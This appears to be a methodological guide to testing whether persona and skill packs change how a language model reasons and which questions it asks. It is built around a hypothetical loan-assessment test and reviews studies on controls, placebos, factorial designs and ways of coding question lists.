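The headline figure covers four persona-profile pairs that the study describes as having the strongest signal. It leaves out the credit analyst, the persona closest to the credit-officer pack, because the study had no matching user profile, even though that persona's average effect across the twelve models was about 0.14, roughly twice the ESG investor's. Nine models showed a credit-analyst effect of at least 0.05, and on average they kept only about 43% of it after pinning.

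The top of the range, 89%, is also shaky. It comes from a small model, gemma-4-E4B-it, in which the effect of the long-only persona went from +0.02 to −0.03. The calculation ignores signs, so it counts this reversal as keeping 150% of the effect. The model's other three personas kept an average of about 69%.

Pinning the evidence was also a fairly mild change, because the personas shared most of their passages even when persona drove retrieval, and each run involved only one search. Agents that choose their own reading over dozens of steps could differ much more in what they read, so evidence selection might explain more of the effect there.

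The split between the three parts depends on the order of the steps. Asaad and colleagues pinned the passages first and then changed the framing. The reverse order would need a condition they didn't run, with a user profile and a search query based on that profile. If that condition had given an average effect of 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1, changing the framing first would have removed 0.15, and pinning afterwards would have removed only 0.018, less than half of the 0.040 it removed in the published order. Asaad and colleagues call the decomposition an accounting exercise, not a causal analysis.

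Results for single filings can be very different. Coca-Cola's report from October 2023 had the largest gap between the long-only investor and the short seller, 1.20 points with persona-driven retrieval. With identical passages the gap was 0.50, or 42% as large. The study attributes most of this disagreement to interpretation, but its own figures suggest that retrieval accounts for more of it. The filing was picked because its first gap was extreme, so some fall was likely anyway. Even with the same eight passages, the long-only persona recommended buying, citing the company's strong liquidity, and the short seller recommended selling, citing a possible $5.6 billion tax bill.

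The prompt required the models to keep the evidence score independent of the role, and they failed to do so. The surviving effect isn't necessarily error, because the study has no correct score for a filing and so can't show whether the neutral reading was any better than the short seller's.

A score also doesn't show which questions a model asked, in what order, or with what criteria. The study's analysis of written explanations comes closer to showing this. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Asaad and colleagues measured how similar each persona's explanation was to the neutral analyst's, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Median similarity rose from 0.721 to 0.805 with pinned passages, then to 0.849 with user profiles. Pinning therefore affected the explanations more than the change of framing did, although the change of framing had the larger effect on the scores. The two steps aren't strictly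 comparable, since the last figure covers five profiles and the others nine personas. Still, retrieval may matter more for a test of reasoning structure than the 69% suggests.

The personas also contained instructions, such as the short seller's "Probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk." When the model dwells on Coca-Cola's tax dispute, it is partly following this instruction, so some of the remaining effect is a prescribed change.

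### Assigning the role to the model or to the user

In the finance study, the effect of a mindset depended heavily on whether it belonged to the model or the user. Describing the user, instead of the model, as focused on downside risk reduced the short seller's effect on the evidence score by 51% to 87%, depending on the model.

But the two versions differ in more than placement. The risk manager's persona told the model to look for hazards and focus on unlikely disasters, while the matching profile described someone who wants to preserve capital and dislikes volatile investments. Switching from one to the other therefore removes a command and changes the wording as well as the person described. Asaad and colleagues found that asking for two scores didn't explain the reduction. With either output format, the profile's effect was only 16% to 39% of the role's, although these extra checks covered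 at most two models. A cleaner test would change only the subject of the sentence, from "You are a risk manager" to "The user is a risk manager."

The benefit was much smaller outside finance. Asaad and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on government reports, medical studies and court opinions, supplying the evidence directly. The median reduction was 32% on government reports, 11% on medical studies and 6% on court opinions, against about 80% for the same model on company filings. The role effects were already tiny on government reports and court opinions, but on medical studies the typical effect was 0.114 with a role and still 0.101 with a profile.

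In the loan test, both packs must therefore assign the role in the same way. If the credit-officer pack begins "You are a credit officer" and the growth-investor pack begins "The user is a growth investor", any difference in the results could come solely from whether the role was given to the model or the user.

### Running a pinned arm and a free arm

Pinning the evidence removes the pack's influence on what the model looks up, which may be the main reason to install the pack. A good credit officer would notice that Marlow's file lacks the contract with its largest customer and go looking for it. With the documents fixed and the tools switched off, the model can only report that the contract is missing.

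This influence can be strong. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Following instructions didn't necessarily improve the agents' work, though. Instruction files written by developers raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

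Pinning the evidence also means someone has to choose it, and the choice can favor one role. The finance study used a neutral query to find passages about outlook, risks and financial trajectory, but the credit persona was instructed to focus on debt and covenants, the conditions attached to loans. If the neutral search missed passages on debt and covenants, that might be why so little of the credit effect survived, though we can't tell from the published results.

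For these reasons, it is usually best to add a free arm with the same cases, model and packs, where the model chooses what to read from a fixed collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides such a collection for research agents, so that testers can study searching and reasoning separately. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent's "web search" tool searches a closed collection. The agent can open only pages that its own searches have returned, and the software serves them from a cache.

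Comparing each pair of logs shows where the reading begins to differ. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) similarly matches traces from runs with and without a skill and marks the stretches where the actions differ.

If a case is too large to paste in full, the tester can also use the free arm to select evidence for the pinned arm. The tester pools every document the model opened under either pack and gives the whole pool to both. Each role then has the documents it would have looked for, provided the pool fits in the context window.

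When the two arms give different results, swapping the reading lists can help explain why. The tester runs the model with the credit-officer pack on the documents it opened under the growth-investor pack, and vice versa. The tester also reruns each pack with its own documents, which completes the four combinations of pack and documents. The tester can then calculate the share of the difference due to reading in two ways, by changing the documents first or by changing the pack first. If the two shares are far apart, the pack's effect depends on what the model has read, and a single percentage can't describe it.

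## Building control packs that separate role, procedure, facts and length

If every run uses the same evidence, a consistent difference between runs with and without the credit-officer pack must come from the pack. But it could come from almost any part of the pack, which gives the model an identity, an order of work, weights for the criteria, a table of default rates, some headings and a lot of extra text. A comparison with no pack measures their combined effect.

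İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a skill with instructions to program in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, by treating each program as a conjecture and trying hard to refute it. A very small model solved 34.8% of a set of problems without the skill and 56.7% with it. It also solved 56.7% when İşcan removed the method and kept only the skill's headings. Comparing only the full skill with no skill would therefore have made the method look responsible for the gain.

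### Control packs for the loan test

A control pack matches the tested pack in some respects and differs from it in one. For the credit-officer pack, these are the most useful:

| Control | What the model receives | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role line only | "You are a credit officer at a commercial bank." | The effect of the role by itself |
| Procedure without role | The steps and criteria, with no mention of credit officers | Whether the procedure needs the role |
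| Facts only | The table of default rates | The information effect |
| Headings only | "Cash flow", "Collateral", "Customers", "Growth", with nothing below them | Whether naming the topics is enough |
| Same content, other name | The credit-officer pack, relabeled as a growth investor's | The effect of the name |
| Other content, same name | The growth-investor pack, relabeled as a credit officer's | The effect of the content |
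| Paraphrases | The credit-officer pack in several different wordings | How much wording matters by itself |
| Unrelated pack of equal length | A guide to ordering office supplies, in the same layout | The effect of length and format |

Few testers have the resources to run all eight control packs, so the choice depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the role changes which questions the model asks, the role line and the two relabeled packs matter most. If the claim is about the whole pack, the headings and the unrelated pack are a good start, because they can quickly show that the content made no difference.

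Deleting text is a safer way to make a control than rewriting it. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) tested skills whose sections could each stand alone and made the reduced versions by cutting whole sections, so the remaining text was unchanged. But deletion also shortens the pack, so the unrelated pack is still needed to show whether length matters.

Relabeling a pack means changing the role's name everywhere it appears, which may include the folder name, the description and the instructions as well as the identity line. Even then, a word like "collateral" hints at a bank. The model may also react to a contradiction between the new name and the instructions, as with a growth investor told to look at growth last. It's therefore best to run all four combinations of name and content, and to check the traces for signs of such a reaction.

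Paraphrasing a pack shows how much results vary with wording alone, which gives a baseline for judging the other differences. Suppose 70% of runs with the credit-officer pack produce a question about a delay, compared with 55% with the growth-investor pack, but three rewordings of the credit-officer pack give 58%, 66% and 73%. The 15-point gap between the roles is then no larger than the gap between two wordings of the same role. Such sensitivity is plausible, since İşcan cites a 2024 experiment in which formatting choices such as spacing and capital letters changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points.

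A test of reasoning structure needs a second version of the headings. The headings "Cash flow, Collateral, Customers, Growth" list the steps of the credit officer's procedure, so a model that follows them is following the prescribed order. Headings that read "Step 1" to "Step 4" keep the layout without the topics.

### What the headings did in the Popperian study

İşcan wrote seven versions of the prompt. Five of them form a ladder, in which each version adds something to the one before:

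1. No skill.
2. Headings only, in Popper's vocabulary.
3. Headings and a numbered procedure.
4. The same with a formula for how severe a test is.
5. The full skill.

The other two were a placebo, which contained general programming advice of the same length and nothing from Popper, and an "anti-skill", which contained instructions to look for confirmation instead of refutation. For the decisive test, İşcan ran the programs produced with only four of the versions against a large set of checks. The small model was Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, and the large one was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

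| Version | Small model, best of eight attempts | Large model, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full skill | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Placebo | 54.3% | 96.9% |

For the small model, the full skill scored the same on average as the version with only its headings. Of the 164 problems, each version solved 12 that the other missed, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6.1 to +6.1 points. The full skill scored 2.4 points above the placebo, with an interval from −4.3 to +9.2. It could therefore still be five points better than either control, but the results rule out crediting the whole 22-point gain to Popper's method.

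"Best of eight" counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts passes, which doesn't help a user who can't tell which attempt passed. With a single attempt, the small model's score rose from 5.5% without the skill to 37.2% with it, an even larger gain than with best of eight. İşcan didn't collect single-attempt scores for the headings or the placebo, so the cause of that gain is unknown.

The headings-only version also included what İşcan calls an "output contract", meaning requirements for the form of the answer. The grading software had to find the right function in each answer before testing it, and it flagged the answers where it couldn't. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from the software being able to read more of the answers, rather than from better programs. A tester should check how often each version produces an unreadable answer before interpreting any other difference.

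The large model had almost no room to improve. İşcan had predicted that the skill would add at least five points, but the model already solved 155 of 163 problems without it, and solving the other eight would have added only 4.9. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the skill helps a strong model on harder problems.

The results were very different when a judge model scored the outputs. İşcan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply a 20-point rubric without knowing which version had produced each output. The average rose at every step of the ladder, from 4.62 with no skill to 9.11 with headings, 13.22 with the procedure, 14.00 with the formula and 14.38 with the full skill. To check the judge, İşcan gave it a fake answer that contained the vocabulary of severity but no code or procedure. The fake received 10 of 20 points for substance, while real outputs from the matching version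 averaged 14. Repeated grading wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the judge was highly consistent.

A useful check on a model that decides whether a loan report "considers the ability to repay" is to include a report made only of headings. If that report gets credit, the model is scoring vocabulary.

The pass rates don't show whether the model's approach changed. The large jump in the judge's scores when İşcan added the procedure might partly reflect such a change, but it's weak evidence because there were only three hand-written cases and the judge gave points to empty labels.

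### Crossing the role with the facts

Controls that isolate one part at a time can miss an effect that needs two parts together. A factorial design catches it by running every combination. For the credit-officer line and the table of default rates, there are four. The percentages here are invented shares of runs in which the model asks about a delay:

| | Without default rates | With default rates |
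| --- | --- | --- |
| Without role line | 50% | 60% |
| With role line | 58% | 80% |

The role adds 8 points without the table and 20 points with it. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(80 − 60) − (58 − 50) = 12 points

A positive interaction means the role has more effect when the model also has the facts, perhaps because the model uses default rates better when acting as a credit officer. An interaction of zero would mean the two effects simply add up. A negative one would suggest that they overlap, for instance because either the role or the table is enough to make the model reason about what could go wrong.

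Role and facts together add 30 points in this example, but the role's share depends on which is added first. The role adds 8 points if it comes before the facts and 20 if it comes after them. The finance study's split between reading and interpretation had the same problem, as does any ladder like İşcan's, where each step measures a part's effect only when the parts below it are present.

Interactions are easy to misread when rates are near 0% or 100%. If the four rates were 85%, 95%, 95% and 98%, the interaction would be −7 points, but only because the second addition could gain at most 5 points. Measuring an interaction as precisely as the average effect of the role also takes about four times as many runs, because with the same number of runs in each cell, its margin of error is about twice as large.

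Huang ran a real design of this kind on data-science tasks. A Gemini model wrote four skills, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. All versions kept the core procedure, and Huang varied whether they included worked examples and reference notes. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks three times each, and the majority result counted. These were the pass rates:

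| | Without reference notes | With reference notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without worked examples | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| With worked examples | 68.5% | 67.5% |

The notes lowered the pass rate by 0.2 points without the examples and by 1.0 point with them, an interaction of −0.8 points. The pass rate with no skill was 68.3%. Huang tested whether a useful part and a harmful part were canceling each other out, and found little sign of it.

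The experiment had limited power to detect an effect, because only 17 of the 56 tasks had a baseline pass rate between 30% and 80%. It also had no positive control (a skill already known to help), so we can't tell whether a helpful skill would have shown an effect on these tasks. The loan test can easily include one. A pack that explicitly tells the model to ask about delays should push the rate close to 100%, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the measurement.

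### Job titles against procedure and data

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compared a role with several kinds of help while keeping the data, the task and the model fixed. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to write programs that learn to make predictions from a dataset. It worked either with no role or as a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. Orogat and colleagues tried each of these five settings in four ways:

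- with nothing else;
- with a plan that the model wrote for itself first;
- with an expert's instructions for how to proceed;
- with a tool that reports each column's type, how many distinct values it has and how many are missing.

The table shows the range of F1 scores across the five role settings on four of the datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

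| Help | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Expert procedure | 64.3–67.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 96.0–100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

Job titles alone made almost no difference. The expert procedure made a very large difference on Yelp and Volkert, and adding a title to it contributed little, since the procedure with no role already scored 96.0 on Yelp. The data tool, which supplied facts without a method, helped on WiFi, made no difference on Yelp or Volkert, and lowered scores on EU-IT.

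The WiFi results also appear to show a strong interaction. Calling the model a researcher added nothing when it had no help, but added 16.6 points when it had the data tool. This may be chance, because Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The perfect scores on Yelp are also somewhat suspicious. The task was to predict star ratings, and a program that never gets one wrong may have used a column that reveals the rating.

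The bigger limitation for a test of reasoning is again that the scores don't show how the model approached the data. Still, if someone reports that an "expert data scientist" pack greatly improved results, these numbers are a good reason to try the procedure without the job title.

### What a role name implies about the case

A role line contains no facts about Marlow, but the model may still infer some from it. Researchers who study how people respond to wording have dealt with this problem for two decades.

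People rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Psychologists have usually treated such framing effects as errors, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that such an effect is an error only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, which means that the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of description.

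Everyday descriptions often fail this condition. Sher and McKenzie's reference entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team with a fixed record of successes and failures. Speakers are more likely to mention the success rate if the team is generally impressive, and the failure rate if it isn't. A manager who hears about the successes has therefore learned something about the team and may reasonably give it more money. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for the beef example, in which "75% lean" suggests to shoppers that ground beef is typically less lean than that.

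A role can leak information in the same way. If a bank gives Marlow's file to a model in the role of "a specialist in failing companies", the model can reasonably infer that Marlow may be failing. "Credit officer" is a weaker hint, but it may suggest that the bank has doubts, or that the reader mainly wants to hear about possible losses. More questions about risk would then be a sensible response to that inference, even if the model's criteria hadn't changed. This is still a framing effect, since the facts available to the model are the same, but anyone who claims that the role changed the criteria has to rule out this explanation.

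Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, worked out how to test for such inferences in people. They studied experiments that change one detail of an invented scenario and treat any change in the answers as the effect of that detail. If Z is the version of the text that person i reads, and B is what the person believes about the background of the case, the requirement is:

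B(i, Z = 1) = B(i, Z = 0)

A change to the text must not also change background beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others that it wasn't. The researchers also asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version of the scenario, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country with closer ties to the United States, and any of these beliefs could have affected their support for an attack.

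The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Asking people to think abstractly:** a statement that the scenario wasn't about any specific country made little difference.
- **Stating the background facts:** this reduced the differences on the stated features and closely related ones, but left the others.
- **Making the detail a matter of chance:** in this version the country had been a fragile democracy until an officer shot at its president. The president either survived, and democracy with him, or died, and the army took over. This worked best, although some differences remained.

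All three also apply to the loan test, and the tester can check them the same way. In separate runs, the tester gives the model the file and one of the role lines, then asks about things the file leaves open, such as whether Marlow has ever missed a payment, whether another bank has already refused this loan, and who will read the recommendation and what they most want to know. The questions should be about things that assigning a role can't change, which is why Dafoe and colleagues asked about the country as it had been ten years earlier. The runs are separate so that the questions don't affect the main results.

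Suppose the model puts the chance of an earlier missed payment at 30% as a credit officer and 10% as a growth investor. The tester can add a line to the file saying that Marlow has always paid on time, and state the reader and purpose in the same words under both roles. If the difference in delay questions remains, the inferred missed payments didn't cause it. To guard against inferences that nobody has thought of, the request can explain, for example, that the bank randomly assigns each file to one of its credit officers or growth investors, so that the role gives the model no information about Marlow.

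The lottery may not work perfectly, so the tester should repeat the background questions after adding it. In another experiment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, employees in an invented company either won or lost a lottery for subsidized childcare, and the two groups still formed different beliefs about the company. Winners may have assumed there were more places.

A role that makes a model gloomier in general will raise its estimate of missed payments, even if the role's name implies nothing about them. Asking a few questions unrelated to risk, such as how old the factory is, can help identify the cause. If the roles differ only on questions about risk, the cause could be either an inference from the role's name or a general shift in tone, and how the roles compare once the facts are stated is the better guide.

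### Controls that aren't neutral

A placebo pack is meant to show what happens when the model receives irrelevant text. For each of the four data-science skills, Huang wrote a placebo about setting up office supplies, with the same layout and a length within 1% of the original. The pass rate was 67.5% with the full skills, 66.9% with the placebos and 68.3% with no skill, so the data-science content had no measurable advantage over the placebos.

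Huang avoids calling the office-supply text a harmless placebo, because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. On the data-cleaning tasks, the pass rate was 57.1% with no skill, 52.4% with the office-supply text and 50.8% with the real skill. These differences may be due to chance, but if they're real, most of the apparent harm from the skill came from adding a long text, whatever its content.

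A placebo on the same activity can do much more. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) describes a test for deciding which skills a public directory should accept. An agent tries a series of freshly generated tasks with and without the skill, and the skill is accepted once there is strong enough evidence that it raises the pass rate. For a published skill on the Associated Press's writing style, Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a placebo of the same length that gave general advice on news writing, verification and corrections but included none of the graded style rules.

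The test accepted the placebo on both models. When it reached that decision, Claude Haiku 5.5 had passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 without it, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had passed 8 of 68 with it and none without it. One graded choice was using "over" in place of "more than". Of the 31 news briefs that called for this, Haiku used "over" in 12 with the placebo and in none without it.

Chettupalli and Dingari think the placebo's advice reminded the models of newsroom conventions they already knew, though their experiment shows that the placebo had an effect, not why. The real skill did far better, with Haiku passing 11 of 13 tasks. If it had been compared only with no skill, we would have attributed the whole improvement to the written rules, including any part that came from the reminder.

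This matters especially in a test of roles, because a one-line persona can work only through such reminders. General advice on careful lending, with no rules and no mention of a credit officer, may have much the same effect as the role line. This advice is worth testing alongside the office-supply pack, because the difference between their results estimates how much of the effect comes from mentioning lending.

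Placebos can also lower scores. On math problems, Chettupalli and Dingari's placebo of general work habits reduced Haiku's pass rate by 5.6 points, while a published math skill reduced it by 5.0, so the skill's math content may have had no effect. (Both tests stopped once a useful gain looked unlikely, which tends to exaggerate drops.) They also wrote a skill full of wrong shortcuts. Nemotron did slightly better with it, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 35% to 1%. In the loan test too, a control might change the number of questions just by making the answers shorter, so the tester should record the answers' length and how many were cut off.

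The run without a pack can be a faulty control as well. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without a skill to see whether outsiders could reconstruct its hidden contents. For the runs without it, they left the skill installed and began the request with an instruction not to use any skills. That suited their purpose, because an outsider can't uninstall a company's skill. In a test of what a pack does, however, the model may still see the pack's name and description. The ban is also an extra instruction that the other runs don't have, and it may stop the model from using other skills that it would normally open. Removing the pack's folder avoids these problems.

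Reusing old runs to save money is even riskier. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated testing a useless skill against stored baseline results from before the model improved. Every decision rule they tried accepted the skill in 65% to 99% of cases. The tester should run all the packs and controls during the same period, in mixed order.

Finally, the whole pack has to reach the model. The full Popperian skill took up about 4,874 tokens, and one way of running the small model would have silently cut the prompt off at 2,048, so İşcan used another. With the prompt cut off, the "full skill" runs would have differed little from runs with no skill, and the lack of any effect would have looked like a finding about the Popperian skill. A hash of the pack as it appears in the final request, like the one for the evidence, catches this kind of mistake.

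## Measuring which questions are asked and in what order

The tester needs a list of questions from each run. A request for a lending recommendation won't reliably produce one, because the model may work through Marlow's file without writing its questions down. The tester therefore has to ask for the questions, sort them into topics and decide how to measure the difference between two lists.

### Three ways to get the questions

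The quickest way to measure this is to ask the model for its questions before it sees the file. The tester gives it the request and one line about the company, then asks it to list the eight most important questions to answer, in order of importance. The documents can't influence this list, so a consistent difference between packs has to come from the packs. The weakness is that a model can produce a good list just by copying the pack's procedure.

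The list of questions should also be fairly long. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) compared advice from a skeptical character and an earnest one, both built on the same model. Asked how to deal with a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation, but only the skeptical character added that the user should document evidence before involving a manager. Brennan and Cheong ran each prompt once, so this is only an illustration. Still, if questions follow the same pattern, a list of three might contain only what any lender would ask, and the questions that reflect the role might come later.

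The tester can also show the model the file first and then ask it to list its remaining questions. This list should leave out questions that the file answers, and it may include new ones. If the market study mentions late deliveries of packaging machines, for instance, the list may include a question about a delay. It's best to collect the lists from before and after the file in separate runs, because a model that has just written eight questions may repeat them.

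The third way is to withhold the file and let the model question a simulated source that answers from it. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good design, in which models conduct psychiatric interviews with simulated patients whose clinical profiles are hidden. The simulator, also a language model, first identifies which item in the profile a question is about. It then writes a reply using only that item and a description prepared in advance, so the interviewing model gets only the information it asks for. If the question matches no item, the simulated patient expresses uncertainty or says the symptom is absent.

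A loan test needs a stricter simulator than DIPSY's, which writes a fresh reply each time, so two runs can receive the same fact in different words. The loan source should return stored answers word for word and, when none matches, reply that it has no information. A reply that Marlow has never missed a payment would add a fact that isn't in the file. The source also shouldn't have access to anyone's verdict on the loan. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) took this precaution with cases from 303 technical forum threads by having the simulated user answer without access to the reported solution.

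Matching questions to facts can still produce errors, perhaps more often with one role's vocabulary than another's, so someone should check a sample of matches from each pack.

The three methods may give different results. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with missing information, using the MT-InfoSeek benchmark. On logic and gene-regulation problems, models often gathered more of the necessary information when they could spread the same total number of questions over several turns. A difference between packs that appears only in lists or only in dialogues is therefore a narrower finding than one that appears in both.

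### Restarting every condition from the same history

Dialogues with a simulated source soon stop being comparable. Suppose the model with the credit-officer pack first asks about cash flow and learns that it fell from $1.5 million to $1.2 million, so it asks why. With the growth-investor pack, the model first asks about the market and learns that machines are arriving late, so it asks about delays. Given the same first answer, the model might have asked the same second question with either pack. By the fifth question, the two runs have collected different facts, and the tester can't tell how much of the difference in later questions comes directly from the packs.

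The tester writes the start of the dialogue in advance, for example three questions with their answers, and gives it to every condition, so the model produces only the next question. Since every condition has the same facts and the same conversation so far, a consistent difference in that question comes from the pack. The tester repeats this with several openings, including some that end with a surprising answer. Reusing an opening can also save money. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that reuses the early part of a conversation and branches from points where the agent's behavior is likely to diverge.

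*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a similar method to measure the effect of a model's own earlier replies. It replays finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and the model's replies altered, so the results exclude any effect of the user responding differently. A fixed opening has a similar limitation, because it measures the pack's direct effect on the next question but leaves out how early differences build on one another. A tester who also wants the total effect should let some dialogues run freely.

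Who wrote the opening matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared three kinds of conversation: those each model generated for itself, fixed ones written by GPT-5.5, and the user messages from those fixed conversations without GPT-5.5's replies. On one type of task, the fixed conversations helped, but only when the replies were included. In the loan test, if the opening came from a credit-officer run, the growth-investor model would be given a credit officer's questions as its own earlier turns and might continue in the same way.

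An opening from a run without any pack is more neutral. Researchers can also put the established facts in the user's message, with no earlier questions. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends comparing the full history, the user's turns alone and the final message alone. It treats the choice of history as part of the experimental treatment, so researchers have to document it.

### Turning questions into topics

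Two models rarely word a question identically, so the tester has to code the questions, which means assigning each one to a topic. Suppose the credit-officer run includes this: "As a lender, what is our exposure if the largest customer leaves or the new line starts late?" A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before the first run, write a list of topics with a definition and an example for each. It should cover both packs, some matters that neither mentions, and an "other" category.
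2. Split compound questions and keep their order. The example becomes one question about losing the customer and another about a late start.
3. Remove role vocabulary. "As a lender, what is our exposure if the new line starts late?" becomes "What happens if the new line starts late?"
4. Mix the questions from all runs and show them to the coders one at a time, without the condition. A whole list would give the pack away by its order.
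5. Have two people code the questions independently, and report how often they agree.

Researchers must choose the topics first, because someone who has read the questions can unintentionally draw the boundaries where the packs happen to differ. The topics also need to be fairly narrow. A single topic called "customers" would cover both "What if the largest customer leaves?" and "Could the largest customer buy more?", hiding the kind of difference the test is meant to detect. Coding each question twice, once with broad topics and once with narrow ones, shows whether the result depends on how broad the topics are.

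Removing role vocabulary can't fully hide which pack produced a question, because some of those words, such as the banker's word "collateral", are also what the question is about. The tester can check how well the blinding worked by asking the coders to guess which pack produced each question. If they do much better than chance, the tester can check whether the result holds for the questions whose pack they couldn't identify.

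Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 85% of questions and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a rare topic. Suppose each coder assigns 10 of 200 questions to "delay", but only five of these are the same. The coders could still agree on 95% of all questions, but their coding of "delay", the topic the claim depends on, would be unreliable. The tester should therefore report agreement for each important topic.

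A language model can do the coding, provided it is given no persona or skill pack. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a model choose which of two business models was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, a founder or an environmental activist. The results for founder and activist differed by 85 percentage points. Assigning topics leaves less room for opinion than predicting success, so a role would probably have a smaller effect on coding. But a coding model with the credit-officer pack in its context could create the difference it is supposed to measure. People should also code a sample to check the model's work.

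### Comparing two coded lists

Suppose coding produces these five topics from each run:

- **Credit-officer pack:** cash flow, collateral, customers, delay, growth.
- **Growth-investor pack:** market, growth, customers, delay, cash flow.

Jaccard overlap is the measure that the finance study used for passages, applied here to topics:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Four topics appear in both lists (cash flow, customers, delay and growth) and six appear in at least one, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means the lists cover the same topics, and 0 means they share none.

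Kendall's tau measures agreement in order. It takes every pair of shared topics and checks whether both lists put them in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The four shared topics form six pairs. Only one pair, customers and delay, is in the same order in both lists, so tau is (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. Tau runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

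Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Here it is 3, because customers and delay match and the other three positions need replacements. Dividing 3 by the length of the lists, which is 5, gives 0.6.

Some simpler changes to a five-question list show how differently the measures behave:

| Change | Jaccard overlap | Kendall's tau | Edit distance |
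| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First question moved to the end | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Two questions replaced by new ones | 0.43 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole list reversed | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| The loan example | 0.67 | −0.67 | 3 |

Jaccard overlap ignores order and repetition. Tau ignores topics that appear in only one list. It is also crude when the lists share few topics, since with two in common it can only be 1 or −1, and with fewer it is undefined. Edit distance reflects both content and order but combines them in one number, so moving one question adds as much distance as replacing two. Reporting overlap and tau together, with edit distance as a summary, is usually more informative.

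None of the three measures weights questions by importance, so replacing a question about repayment counts the same as replacing one about the color of the boxes. They also can't separate changes that the packs prescribe from changes they don't. In the loan example, both lists follow their pack's procedure exactly, and the only topic that neither pack mentions is delay, which comes fourth in both. The large difference in order therefore shows only that the model followed instructions. The tester should recalculate the measures using only the topics that neither pack prescribes, which is another reason to ask for more than five questions. Two runs with the same pack will also differ, so these figures mean little without the noise floor.

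### Scoring whether a question was useful

A pack can change which questions a model asks without making them more useful. MT-InfoSeek measures usefulness with problems in which a known set of missing facts determines the answer. The model asks for one fact per turn, and the software records whether it has collected enough to settle the problem, regardless of the answer it then gives. Huang and colleagues call this final sufficiency and separate it from accuracy because models can guess well. On an earlier medical benchmark, one model was right in roughly 60% to 70% of cases using only the incomplete starting information.

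Order also mattered in MT-InfoSeek's clinical problems, where an early finding determines which question should come next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact.

When the answer is one of several possibilities, expected information gain measures how much a question should narrow them down. Suppose Marlow's cash flow fell while its sales rose, and four explanations seem equally likely: unpaid bills, unsold stock, more expensive cardboard or discounts. This is 2 bits of uncertainty, since two yes-or-no questions would settle it. Asking whether the money is tied up in bills or stock splits the four evenly and gains 1 bit. Asking only whether cardboard became more expensive gains about 0.81 bits on average, because three explanations usually remain. In the guessing-game part of MT-InfoSeek, this kind of score matched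 people's choice of the better question in 76.5% of 200 pairs.

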